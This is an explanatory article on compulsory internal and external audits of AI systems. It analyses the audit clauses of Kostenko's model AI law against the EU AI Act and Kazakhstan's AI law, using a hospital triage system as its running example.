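# Compulsory internal and external audits of AI systems: technical dossiers, logs of past actions and ethical conclusions in a model AI law

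## What is an AI audit, and which model law would make it compulsory?

An AI audit is a systematic check of an AI system, and usually of the organisation behind it, against legal, technical or ethical standards set beforehand. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) add in *Can AI be Auditable?* that the auditor should be independent and that the findings should rest on evidence. One of their examples is COMPAS, a program that parts of the US justice system used to predict whether a defendant would reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica, acting as outsiders and on their own initiative, examined its scores and reported a bias against defendants of colour.

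When audits are compulsory, the law names the systems that need one, and whoever builds or runs such a system has to open it to auditors. *AI Law Model for Ethical Legislation* (Kostenko, 2025) proposes such a law. The book is written as a statute, a "model law", that is not in force anywhere.

### Audits, tests, inspections and certificates

Suppose a public hospital buys a triage system for its emergency department from a software company, which built it and trained it on past records from other hospitals. When a patient arrives, a nurse types in the complaint, age and vital signs, and the system ranks everyone in the waiting room by urgency. Doctors see patients in that order unless the nurse moves somebody up or down. The company releases a new version every few months. One night the system ranks a woman with vague chest symptoms ninth, nobody moves her up, and she waits three hours with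 what turns out to be a heart attack. The company is the developer and the hospital is the operator. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, calls them the "provider" and the "deployer".

Before the sale, the company might test the system by running 10,000 old cases through it and counting how often its ranking matches the judgement of senior doctors. The result would not show whether the old cases resemble this hospital's patients, or whether a tired nurse ever overrules the ranking at night. An auditor would want the test result and would also ask those questions.

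In an inspection, a public official uses a legal right to enter and demand papers, perhaps because the woman's family complained, and may examine just that one night. A certificate is only the final document, which records that a given version met a given standard on a given date, so the company's next update can make it outdated.

Conformity assessment is the check that a product must pass before anyone may sell or use it. The EU AI Act requires it for high-risk systems, which face stricter duties because they can seriously affect people's safety or rights. According to Verma and colleagues, such a system needs a signed declaration of conformity, an entry in an EU database and a CE mark before it reaches the market. In certain cases a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state, examines the documents and the development process. An audit can make the same checks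 at the same stage, or it can take place two years later and examine how a hospital has used the product. People use the terms loosely, though. Verma and colleagues count a notified body's assessment as an external audit, so a report's title doesn't reliably show what was checked.

### The comparison with company accounts

The split between internal and external audit is familiar from company accounts. A large company employs its own auditors, who examine the books all year and report to the board. An outside accounting firm then examines the annual accounts and signs an opinion for shareholders and lenders, who cannot look at the books themselves. The internal auditors know more about the company, including its weak spots. In theory, the outside firm has less to lose from reporting bad news, although the company pays it too.

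AI audits are similarly either internal or external. According to Verma and colleagues, internal teams check source code, training data and model quality while the developers can still make changes. Outsiders put little trust in these audits, partly because each organisation does them in its own way and partly because the results are seldom shared outside it. External auditors are more independent, but they may start only after the system is in use, when a fault can go on doing harm while the developer fixes it.

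The comparison fails on standards, because financial auditors have settled tools, metrics and training, and Verma and colleagues find no equivalent for AI. Two auditors of the triage system could disagree about what makes a queue fair without either making a mistake, whereas accountants will mostly agree on whether a debt exists.

Any audit also needs material to examine. Verma and colleagues use "auditability" to mean the documents, traceable data and access to logs that let an outsider evaluate a system, even one whose inner workings nobody can explain. They distinguish this from transparency, by which they mean that information about the system is available. Kostenko does not make this distinction, and places the model law's main audit clause in an article on transparency.

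### What a model law is

A model law is a text in the form of a statute that legislatures may copy, adapt or ignore. International bodies often adopt model laws, and the Interparliamentary Assembly of the Commonwealth of Independent States (IPA CIS), where delegations from the parliaments of former Soviet republics meet, has a procedure for doing so. Its regulation on drafting model acts, *Положение о разработке модельных законодательных актов и рекомендаций Межпарламентской Ассамблеи* (2026), sets out the current rules and defines a model law as a legislative act that serves as a recommendation and is meant to bring national laws closer together.

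Under these rules, a parliament, a CIS body or one of the Assembly's own organs proposes a subject. A drafter writes the text, a permanent commission examines it, and the national parliaments have 30 days to comment. After a plenary vote, the Assembly publishes the act and sends it to the parliaments. They must then report how they used it or why they consider it unsuitable, but they do not have to pass any legislation.

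The Assembly's model law on AI technologies went through similar stages. Абломейко, Абломейко and colleagues presented the main provisions of a model AI law at a Minsk conference in March 2024 (*Основные положения модельного закона «Об искусственном интеллекте»*, 2024). The United Institute of Informatics Problems of the Belarusian academy of sciences drafted the adopted text, according to its own notice (UIIP NAS of Belarus, *Model Law "On Artificial Intelligence Technologies" Adopted by the CIS Interparliamentary Assembly*, 2025). On 6 March 2025 the Assembly's commission on science and education approved a draft that took in comments from experts and parliaments, and the plenary adopted it on 18 April 2025. The law joined a stock of 714 model laws and other documents. The next step was to send it to the member parliaments, according to IPA CIS's *Heads of CIS Parliaments Adopted Number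 of Documents at 58th Plenary Session* (2025).

IPA CIS's *Ethical Standards, Implementation in Economy, Safety of Use* (2025) mentions common terminology, common principles and state support for AI in production, the economy and everyday life. None of the announcements mentions audits, so it is unclear whether the adopted articles require any.

Two CIS members have since moved ahead with their own AI laws. Kazakhstan adopted one on 17 November 2025, according to *Current Issues in Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Kazakhstan* (Khamidullina and Greshnikov, 2026). Russia's upper house approved another on 17 July 2026, which Interfax's *Russian Federation Council approves law on developing AI technologies* (2026) describes as a law on large foundational models, those with at least a billion parameters. The dates alone do not establish whether the model law influenced either text.

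### Kostenko's monograph

Kostenko's text has less authority with legislators than the CIS text because no assembly adopted it. Oleksii Kostenko is a senior researcher at the Institute of Information, Security and Law of Ukraine's National Academy of Legal Sciences. On 29 September 2025 the institute recommended the manuscript for publication, which is not the same as recommending its enactment. SciFormat, a publisher in Calgary, published it the same year under an open licence.

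The stated aim is to warn against mechanically copying foreign AI laws and to offer something better suited to national conditions, especially Ukraine's. Kostenko lists the gaps found by reviewing American, EU and Chinese rules. Two concern audit: a lack of effective mechanisms for independent audit with a firm legal basis, and too little institutional capacity to carry out such audits.

The book's form makes it hard to use. Its 65 numbered chapters range from definitions and risk classes to a right to "non-algorithmic existence" and the digital citizenship of AI. Many begin with several paragraphs of general text, then repeat the content in numbered articles that include citations to scholarly literature. The text is called "this Law" in most places and "this Code" in some, and the country is called only "the State". Kostenko presents the book as both a draft law and an "analytical and regulatory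 warning", so it is not always clear which sentences are meant to be binding. The CIS drafting rules, which do not apply to Kostenko, forbid repetition within a model act and require terms that allow only one reading. The monograph would break both rules, and this seriously weakens its audit provisions.

The imprint page lists three reviewers: Siddhartha Paul Tiwari of Google Asia Pacific, Adi Fahrudin of Universitas Bhayangkara Jakarta Raya, and Nataliya Onishchenko of the Koretsky Institute of State and Law in Ukraine. There is no known independent review since publication, and no sign that any parliament has used the text.

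Ukraine seems to be moving toward EU-style rules instead. According to *Парламентське дослідження щодо законодавчого регулювання використання технологій штучного інтелекту* (Дослідницька служба Верховної Ради України, 2026), a study by the Ukrainian parliament's research service, the country has no special AI law, and the Ministry of Digital Transformation is due to submit a bill to the government in the fourth quarter of 2026. The research service recommends building on the EU AI Act and the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, though its study does not express parliament's official position. The study discusses the work of several Ukrainian scholars but does not cite Kostenko. A separate draft law from May 2026, *Проєкт Закону України «Про штучний інтелект»*, also uses EU concepts such as providers, placing on the market and general-purpose models.

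So the model law is a poor guide to what Ukraine will legislate. It is worth studying because a single clause of article 19.2 combines internal audit, external audit, full access to documents and ethical review, and a legislature that adopted the clause would have to work out what each of those means.

### Four risk classes, stated twice

Chapter 5 sorts AI systems into four classes, much as the EU AI Act does, and gives each its own audit duty. Kostenko states these duties in both the chapter's opening text and article 5.1, but the two versions do not match.

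| Class | Examples in the model law | Audit duty in the opening text | Audit duty in article 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Social scoring; subconscious manipulation of users' choices | None, since development and use are illegal | None; the ban also covers testing and distribution |
| High risk | Decisions on access to healthcare, education, work or justice; critical infrastructure | Ethical and technical audits | Independent technical and ethical audit before commissioning |
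| Limited risk | Chatbots, marketing tools, pre-selection of job applicants | A basic audit | Periodic simplified audits for distortion of information, covert manipulation and discrimination |
| Minimal risk | Spam filters, translation, autofill | None, but a declaration of conformity in case of mass use | None; voluntary checks, and a voluntary declaration above one million users |

Only article 5.1 requires the audit of a high-risk system to be independent and to take place before launch. A developer who relied on the opening text could have its own staff audit the system a year after launch and plausibly claim to have complied. The two versions also differ on whether the declaration of conformity is mandatory for a spam filter with two million users.

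The risk classes also overlap. Software that sorts job applications without making the final decision is listed as limited-risk, but the high-risk class includes systems that "make or prepare" decisions on access to employment, and sorting applications looks a lot like preparing such decisions. Recommendation systems are listed under both limited and minimal risk, so it is unclear whether they need periodic audits or none. Chapter 6 also requires generative systems, meaning those that produce text, images or other content, to be audited by independent accredited bodies. A customer-service chatbot built on a language model would therefore need a simplified audit under one chapter and an independent audit under the next.

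The definitions in article 3.1 do not help much either. They give three criteria for a high-risk system, one of which is that it "is subject to mandatory registration and audit". This is circular for anyone trying to find out whether a system must be audited.

The hospital's triage system is easier to classify because it prepares decisions that directly affect access to healthcare, which article 5.1 lists as high-risk. It would therefore need an entry in a national register and an independent technical and ethical audit before it ranked any patients. After that, it would need human involvement in critical decisions, a Chief AI Officer with supervisory powers, and annual reports on incidents, failures and complaints.

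### Article 19.2, clause by clause

The purpose of Article 19.2 is to make the key aspects of an AI system open, accessible and verifiable for its various stakeholders. The article then sets out four duties.

The first is disclosure. It covers who developed the system, where the training data came from, how representative the data are, whether they were collected lawfully, which architecture the developer used, and the system's purpose and limits, including error probabilities. For the triage system, this means naming the source of the old patient records and saying so if, for example, few of those patients were over eighty. The clause does not specify whether this information should go to patients, the regulator or the general public.

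Users, regulators and third parties must also be notified when an AI system has made or supported a decision, and told whether its role was full automation, decision support or auxiliary analysis. The hospital would presumably choose "decision support", since a nurse can reorder the queue. If no nurse ever does, that label overstates how much humans are involved.

The third clause requires an audit log, a running record of key parameters, events, configuration changes, the data used and human interventions. The log must permit retrospective analysis of the system's actions "in a certain time period". This could mean the period an analyst chooses to examine or the period for which the operator must keep the log, and the clause gives no length. For the woman with the heart attack, the log should show which version was running, what the nurse typed in, how the system ranked her and whether anyone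 changed the queue.

The audit clause requires "mandatory audit mechanisms" of two kinds, internal and external. Its wording is "both ... and", so an internal review cannot replace an external one. Internal audit takes place "at the level of the developer, operator or authorized regulatory body". Including the regulatory body is strange, since a regulator's review would normally count as external. The "or" is also a problem, because it could mean that an audit at any one of the three levels is enough.

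Two definitions in article 3.1 add to the problem. The first defines an AI audit as a check by "independent experts or authorized bodies". A developer's own staff are neither, so the in-house audit that article 19.2 requires does not count as an AI audit. The second defines an AI system operator as a public body, or an institution it designates, that runs the system "in proceedings". This definition seems to come from the chapter on courts. Read literally, it would leave the hospital outside the clause, but a sensible court would probably read "operator" in its ordinary sense.

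Auditors get access to "the full technical dossier" (the file on the system's design, data, tests and risks), training and testing documentation, and risk scenarios. The wording could mean that only external auditors get this access, although there is no obvious reason for internal auditors to see less. The chapter's opening text provides only for "proper access" to the dossier, and a company protecting trade secrets would quote that wording to limit access.

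Auditors may also read ethical conclusions, the written results of an ethical examination, "in cases where they are mandatory for high-risk applications". The clause does not require auditors to write an ethical conclusion themselves. It also leaves unclear whether every high-risk system needs one or only some do.

Article 19.2 does not limit the audit duty by risk class, so on its own it would require internal and external audits even of a spam filter, which chapter 5 expressly exempts. Lawyers usually apply the more specific rule, which here would be chapter 5, but the model law's own rule on conflicts (article 2.5) covers only conflicts between this law and other legislation. The triage system does not raise this problem, because both chapters require an audit of it. However, article 19.2 does not specify when the hospital's audits must take place, who receives the report, or what happens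 if the auditors conclude that the system has been ranking chest pain too low.

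## Who must audit an AI system, and how often?

Article 19.2 makes internal and external audits compulsory but gives no dates. Kostenko sets the dates in other chapters, each on a separate principle such as accountability, continuous supervision or resilience, and these dates conflict. A hospital that wants to know when to have its triage system audited would have to collect the clauses and decide which prevail. It would also have to work out which audits it must arrange itself and which the software company must arrange.

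### Most of the work falls to the operator

Article 13.1 requires every AI system to have an operator who is "personally responsible" for keeping it within the law. The operator appoints the people who monitor and audit the system, records changes and incidents, and gives inspectors and auditors access to technical and organisational information. The hospital is the operator of the triage system. Article 3.1 gives a narrow courtroom definition of an operator, but a later entry in the same list defines an "AI operator" as any person or organisation that uses, manages or integrates an AI system, which clearly includes the hospital.

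The hospital doesn't hold most of what an auditor would ask for, because the company has the training data, test results and source code. Under article 13.1, the operator should settle who does what when several parties share responsibility, so the hospital would need to write the auditor's access into the purchase contract. Otherwise, it would have to give the auditor documents that it may have no right to demand from the company.

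Article 18.2 makes the developer liable for design errors, poor training and missing documentation. Article 20.2 requires both developers and operators to carry out regular audits for bias, but sets no interval. In a passage in chapter 22, before article 22.1, Kostenko also requires everyone who creates, implements, maintains or sells AI systems to have an external audit at least once a year. The company and the hospital would each need one, so if the company has sold the same triage system to forty hospitals, more or less the same product would need 41 external audits a year. Chapter 22 has no rule allowing one hospital to rely on another's audit.

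Article 18.4 requires the outside auditor of a high-risk system to be independent of both the developer and the operator. The auditor examines the algorithms, the data sources, the system's level of autonomy, and the means of controlling it or rolling it back. Under article 18.2, an auditor who issues a certificate without due diligence or conducts an audit only as a formality is also liable. Some chapters require "certified experts" and others "certified conformity assessment bodies", which matters to a hospital that hopes to satisfy several clauses with one audit.

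The regulator can audit and stress-test a high-risk system, demand explanations, and suspend it. Since article 19.2 counts the regulator's audit as internal, a hospital that the regulator audited in March could argue that its internal audit for the year is done. The article does not rule this out, although the hospital would then have no check of its own.

Article 19.2 also requires in-house audits, which do not count as AI audits under article 3.1(8). One way to resolve this is to define an internal audit by who receives the report instead of who employs the auditor. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, describe internal audit as a function that reports directly to the board and may be partly or entirely outsourced. A hospital that hired outside specialists to audit the triage system for its board would then have an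 internal audit in the professional sense and an "AI audit" in Kostenko's. But it would be paying outsiders for both internal and external audits, and the people who know the system best would not be doing either.

### A regulator with many names

Chapter 18 alone uses three names for what looks like the same agency: the National Agency for AI Ethics and Oversight, the National Agency for the Oversight of Artificial Intelligence Systems, and the National Agency for Ethics and Supervision of AI. Loose translation might explain these variations, but it doesn't explain the other bodies named in the law. A "Central Executive Body in the field of AI" can suspend systems under article 17.4, an independent body or agency runs the monitoring infrastructure under article 15.5, and a National Ethics and Non-Discrimination Authority writes a yearly fairness report under article 20.4. Article 3.1 describes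 the National AI Ethics Council as advisory, but under article 16.4 the decision to withdraw a system rests on the conclusion of an "AI Ethics Council", which may or may not be the same council.

The hospital would face this problem after the missed heart attack, when it would have to notify the National Agency under article 18.5 and, separately, the National Centre for Monitoring the Safety of Artificial Intelligence under article 21.5. Article 15.4 also requires written notice to "the authorized state authorities", but it is unclear which those are. The deadline for notifying the National Centre is inconsistent too, because the opening text of chapter 21 allows up to 24 hours and article 21.5 requires the notice immediately. An operator who notified the wrong office would therefore have a reasonable excuse. A legislature could fix all this by naming one body and listing its powers.

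### The intervals

The table lists every fixed interval in the chapters on accountability, supervision, legal responsibility and safety.

| Clause | Check | At least once every | Applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.2 | Internal audit | Year | AI systems generally |
| 13.2 | External audit | Two years | AI systems generally |
| 15.2 | Internal audit, and possibly external audit | Six months | AI systems generally |
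| 15.3 | Certification, with technical, legal, ethical and security audits | Two years | High-risk systems |
| 18.5 | Ethical assessment | Two years | Public-sector systems |
| 21.4 | Independent audit of resilience to attacks and failures | Year | "Critical digital systems" |
| Chapter 22, before 22.1 | External accountability audit | Year | Organisations that create, implement, maintain or sell AI systems |

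Article 18.4 adds an external audit of high-risk systems that is merely "periodic".

These intervals don't strictly contradict each other, because each is a minimum. A hospital that arranges an internal and an external audit every six months also meets the yearly and two-yearly requirements for those audits. But this reading makes the longer intervals redundant, since the shortest always applies. Courts dislike readings that make a clause redundant, and Kostenko presumably had a reason for writing "two years" in article 13.2. Under article 3.3, readers should resolve ambiguous terms in favour of human rights and safety, which slightly supports the stricter reading, but "two years" is not an ambiguous term.

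Article 15.2 calls for "regular (at least once every six months) internal audits and external audits", and the six-month minimum could apply to both kinds of audit or only to internal ones. The second reading seems better, because the yearly external audit under chapter 22 would be pointless if article 15.2 already required two a year. Even on that reading, the yearly internal audit in article 13.2 is redundant.

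A more generous reading might be that the clauses require audits of different things. The audit in chapter 22 covers risk management, legal and ethical compliance, public transparency and incident response, which are mostly features of an organisation. The audit in article 13.2 could then examine the system itself. This division would be sensible, since an organisation with excellent procedures can still run a bad model. But article 13.2 does not limit its audit to the system, and a developer would be right to question the distinction.

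### Events that start a check early

Some checks depend on events instead of the calendar, and the most important of these events is launch. Article 5.1 requires an independent audit of a high-risk system before launch, and article 4.3 requires another afterwards but sets no deadline for it.

After a system's launch, article 15.3 provides for unscheduled inspections following user complaints, recorded incidents, reports of threats or deviations from expected behaviour. The "user" of the triage system is arguably the nurse, so a complaint from the family of the woman with the heart attack might not trigger an inspection until the hospital records the night as an incident. The family can also use article 24.4, which lets anyone, including a journalist or a researcher, initiate an independent legal review of a public-sector system if they reasonably suspect that it violates constitutional rights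 or principles of good governance. Chapter 4 also requires a "public audit" once a system has caused damage.

Any change in functionality, architecture or decision-making logic must be reported within 15 calendar days, but the clause doesn't identify who must report it. The company that writes an update and the hospital that installs it could each assume that the other has done so. The report also doesn't trigger an audit. If a new version ranked chest pain lower than the old one, the report could arrive two weeks after patients started waiting longer, and article 15.3 would not require anyone to examine the new ranking before the next scheduled check. Article 17.2 requires an independent ethical examination before any update that may affect people's rights, but somebody must first recognise that the update may affect them.

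Only public authorities face a deadline for starting an audit after something goes wrong. Under article 18.5, an authority that detects a human rights violation or a significant risk of harm must suspend the system, offer people a non-automated alternative and start an independent audit within five working days. If the hospital confirms on a Monday that the system misranked the woman, the audit must begin by the following Monday. In the meantime, nurses would rank patients by hand, and under article 15.4 the system could go back into use only with an updated certificate or a favourable opinion from the authorities.

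Five working days is very little time to find an independent auditor, agree terms and arrange access to the company's files. A hospital could meet the deadline only if it already had a contract in place. The audit also has no completion deadline, so an authority could comply by starting promptly and then taking a year to finish. The duty applies only if the hospital decides it has detected a significant risk. One missed heart attack could be a sign of a faulty model or an isolated error, and the people who decide which it is are the same people who would have to switch the system off.

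### Twenty-four months at the hospital

Both calendars below assume that the triage system begins ranking patients on the first day of month 1. In the strict calendar, the six-month interval applies to both internal and external audits, the system counts as a "critical digital system" (article 3.1 does not define the term, but article 5.1 lists healthcare under critical infrastructure), and checks with different subjects are kept separate. In the lenient calendar, article 13.2 sets the intervals, the passage in chapter 22 is set aside as introductory because it precedes the numbered articles, and checks are combined wherever one team could do them together. Both calendars include a certificate before launch because article 14.1 bars uncertified systems from high-risk areas.

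| End of month | Strictest reading | Most lenient reading |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Independent technical and ethical audit; separate certification | One independent audit that also serves for certification |
| 6 | Internal audit; external audit | Nothing |
| 12 | Internal audit; external audit; resilience audit | Internal audit |
| 18 | Internal audit; external audit | Nothing |
| 24 | Internal audit; external audit; resilience audit; recertification; ethical assessment | Internal audit; one outside review that serves as external audit, recertification and ethical assessment |

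The strict reading requires twelve checks in the two years after launch, and the lenient reading requires three. Outsiders would examine the system eight times under the strict reading and once under the lenient one. These counts exclude annual reports and the inspections and audits that would follow an incident.

The lenient reading is weak because it ignores the six-month interval for internal audits in article 15.2. A careful hospital lawyer would probably end up in between, with an internal audit every six months and an external one every year. That makes six checks over two years, and the second external audit could also serve as the recertification and the ethical assessment. This schedule is reasonable for a system that decides how long sick people wait, but the lawyer would have pieced it together from three chapters and could not be sure that the regulator had read them the same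 way.

If the company releases a new version every three months, it will release eight in the two years. On the lenient reading, the first outsider to examine the system after launch would see the eighth update. On the strict reading, an external auditor would see every second version, so even with twelve checks, some versions would go unexamined by outside auditors while they were ranking patients.

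### In the EU, most developers of stand-alone systems check themselves

The EU AI Act, by contrast, requires its main check before a system is sold, places the duty on the developer, and in many cases involves no outsider. Article 43, in its 2024 wording, provides two procedures. Under Annex VI, the developer checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, compares the technical documentation with the rules for high-risk systems, and confirms that its design process and its plan for monitoring the product after sale match that documentation. It then signs the declaration of conformity itself. Under Annex VII, a notified body assesses the quality management system and the documentation, issues a certificate, and carries out periodic audits.

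Among the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, allow the developer to choose between its own check and one by a notified body. The developer has this choice only if it has applied harmonised standards (technical standards that the EU has officially recognised) or equivalent specifications. Otherwise, it must go to a notified body. For the other uses in Annex III, including employment, education and access to essential services, article 43 prescribes the developer's own check.

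Annex III lists systems for triaging emergency patients, so under that list the company could assess the hospital's system itself and sell it without an outside audit. If the software also counts as a medical device, the medical device rules decide the procedure instead, and they usually require a notified body to assess software that informs diagnosis or treatment. In practice, the outside check on the triage system would probably come from medical device law.

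The Act has no equivalent of the six-month or yearly audit. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, and a notified body's certificate for an Annex III system lasts at most four years, twice as long as certification under the model law. The hospital, as operator, must use the system according to the instructions, assign people to oversee it and monitor how it works, but it does not have to commission an audit. The Act costs the operator far less than Kostenko's text would and assigns duties much more clearly, but it provides for no regular outside review of how the nurses in this hospital use the ranking.

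None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them and entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems on the Annex III list, a delay of sixteen months, and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in regulated products, a delay of a year.

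According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. Article 43 is in section 5, but article 16, which obliges developers to carry out the assessment, is in section 3. The assessment therefore becomes compulsory only on the new dates.

Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains the delay as time for the EU's standardisation committee to publish standards. Developers who follow them will benefit from a presumption of conformity. Detailed standards matter a great deal for self-assessment, because vague legal requirements leave developers plenty of room to judge their own products leniently, and a detailed standard removes some of that room. Because of the delay, there is also no record yet of how thoroughly developers assess high-risk systems under the Act.

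### Kazakhstan makes the audit a condition for a list

Kazakhstan's AI law requires much less. The parliamentary file copy of *Об искусственном интеллекте* (Parliament of Kazakhstan, 2025) dates from September 2025, two months before adoption, so details of the enacted wording may differ. Under Article 17, the owner or holder of a system classifies it as minimal, medium or high risk according to what would happen if it failed, following general rules for classifying information systems. Article 18 requires the owner or holder to manage risks throughout the system's life and to update the risk assessment at least once a year.

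The audit requirement appears only in article 19. Government bodies for each sector publish lists of "trusted" high-risk systems, and the article requires an audit only for systems whose owners want them listed. Article 20 applies the existing rules for auditing information systems and adds checks on whether the training data were of good quality and lawfully used, and whether the system has any prohibited function, such as manipulating people without their awareness. Article 20 doesn't say how often the audit must be repeated.

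A hospital in Almaty with the same triage system would need only to classify it and review its risks every year. High-risk systems that belong to critical communications infrastructure or create state information resources must also meet the security requirements for state systems, which may lead to further checks under other legislation.

The list could still become important if public hospitals bought only trusted systems, because developers would then seek audits without any statute compelling them. But a developer who suspects that an audit would go badly can choose not to apply, so the audits would tend to reach the systems that need them least. Kostenko's law would, at least on paper, require that developer to undergo an audit.

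### Internal audit at frontier AI companies

Frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced models, already hire outsiders to test particular models for dangerous capabilities. Gomez and colleagues find little evidence that anyone checks the wider organisation: who can access an unreleased model, whether the safety committee can stop a release in practice, and whether the company follows its own safety rules. They propose that these companies set up internal audit functions like those that listed firms, banks and public institutions have had for decades. Their paper analyses options drawn from auditing standards and research on AI governance, and does not report a trial at any company.

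Under the proposal, a chief audit executive would draw up a plan based on the company's main risks, the board would approve it, and the findings would go straight to the board. The staff could be in-house, outsourced, or a mixture. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixture under an internal chief, because the company can then limit outside specialists' access to sensitive material to what each task needs. An in-house team reduces the risk of leaks but raises more doubts about independence than outsiders do.

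Their treatment of frequency is the most useful part for anyone drafting a law. They divide audits by what the auditor looks at and ask how quickly the findings go out of date:

| Level | What the auditor examines | How fast findings age | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Dangerous capabilities, reliability of safeguards | Fast, because attacks and models keep changing | High |
| System | Access controls, logging, monitoring, response to incidents | More slowly | Medium |
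| Governance | Board oversight, release decisions, powers to stop or escalate | Slowly | Low |

The three levels call for different audit intervals, which could range from yearly to continuous, with quick reviews when something unexpected happens. At the hospital, this might mean checking the ranking after every software release, the logs and the nurses' overrides every six months, and the division of responsibilities once a year. Kostenko sets intervals mainly by whether the auditor is internal or external, but a single interval for a whole system will mean auditing the model too rarely and the division of responsibilities more often than necessary.

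Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate of one major frontier model release about every 110 days. At that pace, six or seven models would appear in two years, and a company could release most of them without an external audit while still following the interval in article 13.2. However, auditing every release is expensive, can delay launches, and takes scarce specialists away from other safety work. Gomez and colleagues accept this trade-off and suggest that companies build up their audits as their models become more capable.

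Many frontier developers have already signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which commits them to assign responsibility for checking how they manage systemic risk and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. Companies may decide how to organise these checks, and the code does not require an outside auditor for them.

### How far self-assessment can be trusted

The EU and Kazakhstan both rely heavily on the people responsible for a system to assess it, with good reason. Insiders can see the code before release, examine failed experiments, and ask colleagues why somebody changed a setting, all without sending confidential material outside the company. External audits also require enough competent auditors. Kostenko complains that states lack the institutions to carry out independent audits, yet proposes a law that could require eight outside checks of one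 hospital system in two years. If there are too few competent auditors, compulsory external audits will lead to long queues or careless reports, and a serious internal check would protect patients better than either.

An internal assessor has something to lose by reporting a fault. An employee who finds that the triage system underrates chest pain in older women is in effect asking their employer to accept a delay, pay for repairs and notify forty hospitals. Reporting to the board helps, because the developers' manager can no longer suppress the finding, but the board also wants the product to sell. Gomez and colleagues note that competition rewards speed and that independence is hard to preserve in fast-moving companies still run by their founders. Patients take no part in these discussions, and most will never learn that the assessment took place.

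Self-assessment therefore seems most useful as a frequent check between outside audits, and least adequate when it is the only check on a system that affects people who didn't choose it. A workable rule for the hospital would require the company to test every release, and an outside auditor to examine the system before launch, after a serious incident and perhaps once a year. The auditor could also repeat a sample of the company's tests. Knowing that any test might be repeated would give the company a reason to do them properly. This is close to the middle reading of Kostenko's clauses, although they don't require the external auditor to check the internal audits.

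The first self-assessment is deciding whether a system is high-risk. In Kazakhstan the owner or holder makes this decision and can avoid the stricter rules by choosing a lower class. Kostenko warns in the book's abstract that developers may manipulate the classification to escape checks, but chapter 5 of the model law lists the criteria without naming who applies them. If the software company applied them and put the triage system in the limited-risk class, article 5.1 would no longer require an independent audit before launch, and chapter 5 would require only periodic simplified audits.

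## What is in the technical dossier, and who may read it?

An audit usually starts with the developer's own file on the system. Article 19.2 entitles auditors to "the full technical dossier" but does not define it. The closest definition is in article 19.5, where Kostenko lists the technical documentation that every high-risk system must have.

Many developers would struggle to produce this documentation. According to Verma and colleagues, AI developers often treat documentation as optional and too time-consuming, partly because they work on several projects at once. Data sets from outside suppliers are especially hard to document. The triage company relied on other hospitals' records, so it may know little about how those hospitals recorded heart attacks.

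### The six parts of the file

The decision architecture is a diagram of how an input becomes an output. It shows the stages of data processing, the connections between subsystems and the points where a human can step in. For the triage system, it would show the steps from the nurse entering a patient's data to the patient being placed in the queue. This helps an auditor find steps that lie outside the model. For example, a fixed rule might move every patient without a blood pressure reading to the bottom half of the queue. Testing the model alone would miss this rule, but the diagram should include it.

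The description of algorithmic logic covers the type of model, how the company trained and validated it, and its basic hyperparameters (settings that engineers choose before training). It also covers the loss function, the formula that scores the model's mistakes during training. Training adjusts the model to lower this score, so an auditor can see from the formula which mistakes the company treated as serious. Suppose the penalty for each patient is the square of the difference between the model's ranking and the senior doctors' ranking. Ranking a heart attack ninth instead of first gives a penalty of 8² = 64. Ranking a sprained ankle first instead of ninth gives the same penalty, although treating an ankle early does that patient no harm. The auditor could then ask why the company didn't penalise dangerous delays more heavily.

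Article 19.5 also lists an audit trail that connects inputs, intermediate calculations and results, with protection against forgery. This is odd in a dossier, because the log comes from the hospital and the dossier is the company's file. Presumably the dossier should describe the logging system, and the auditor can check whether the hospital's logs match the description.

The human intervention procedures set out when a person must check the output, who that person is, and how they can change or suspend the result. An auditor can use the log to check whether staff follow these procedures. If the nurse is supposed to review the bottom of the queue every half hour and the log contains no reviews between midnight and six, staff are not following the procedure.

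The risk map covers technical, social and legal risks, the limits of permissible use, and the conditions for switching the system off. After the missed heart attack, an auditor would check whether the map listed vague chest symptoms in women as a risk. If it did, the auditor would ask what the company had done about the risk. If it didn't, the auditor would ask why the company's tests had missed the problem. Without conditions for switching the system off, the hospital would have to decide after the event how many missed heart attacks are too many.

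The final part covers training and testing: where the data came from, proof that the company obtained it lawfully, how much there was, how the company cleaned it, and how well the system performed. Article 19.5 names four performance measures. Suppose the company tests the system on 1,000 patients, of whom 50 need urgent care. The system marks 40 patients as urgent, 30 of them correctly.

| Measure | Meaning | Result |
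|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all patients classified correctly | (30 + 940) / 1,000 = 97% |
| Precision | Share of "urgent" labels that are right | 30 / 40 = 75% |
| Recall | Share of urgent patients found | 30 / 50 = 60% |
| F1 score | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) ≈ 0.67 |

A company would quote the 97% in a sales brochure, but an auditor would ask about the 20 urgent patients the system missed. Results can also differ between groups in ways the totals don't show. If 20 of the urgent patients were women and the system found only 8 of them, recall would be 40% for women and 73% for men. Article 19.5 requires an analysis of bias, but it doesn't require the company to report results for each group.

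### What Annex IV adds

An auditor would also want to know about past incidents and earlier audits, which article 19.5 omits. Article 9.5 requires both in a separate package that the developer or operator must provide before a high-risk system goes into use. Article 3.1 defines another set of documents, "methodological documentation", which includes "passports" for the model and the data sets. Article 12.2 adds a published "system card". These sets of documents overlap, and it is unclear whether "the full technical dossier" means one of them or all of them. An auditor would be wise to ask for all of them, and a legislature should merge the lists.

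The EU AI Act sets the minimum contents of the technical documentation in a single list, Annex IV. According to the European Commission's *Article 11*, a high-risk system must have this documentation before it goes on sale. The annex, reproduced in Springlex's *Annex IV Technical documentation referred to in Article 11(1)*, has nine points, starting with a general description of the system.

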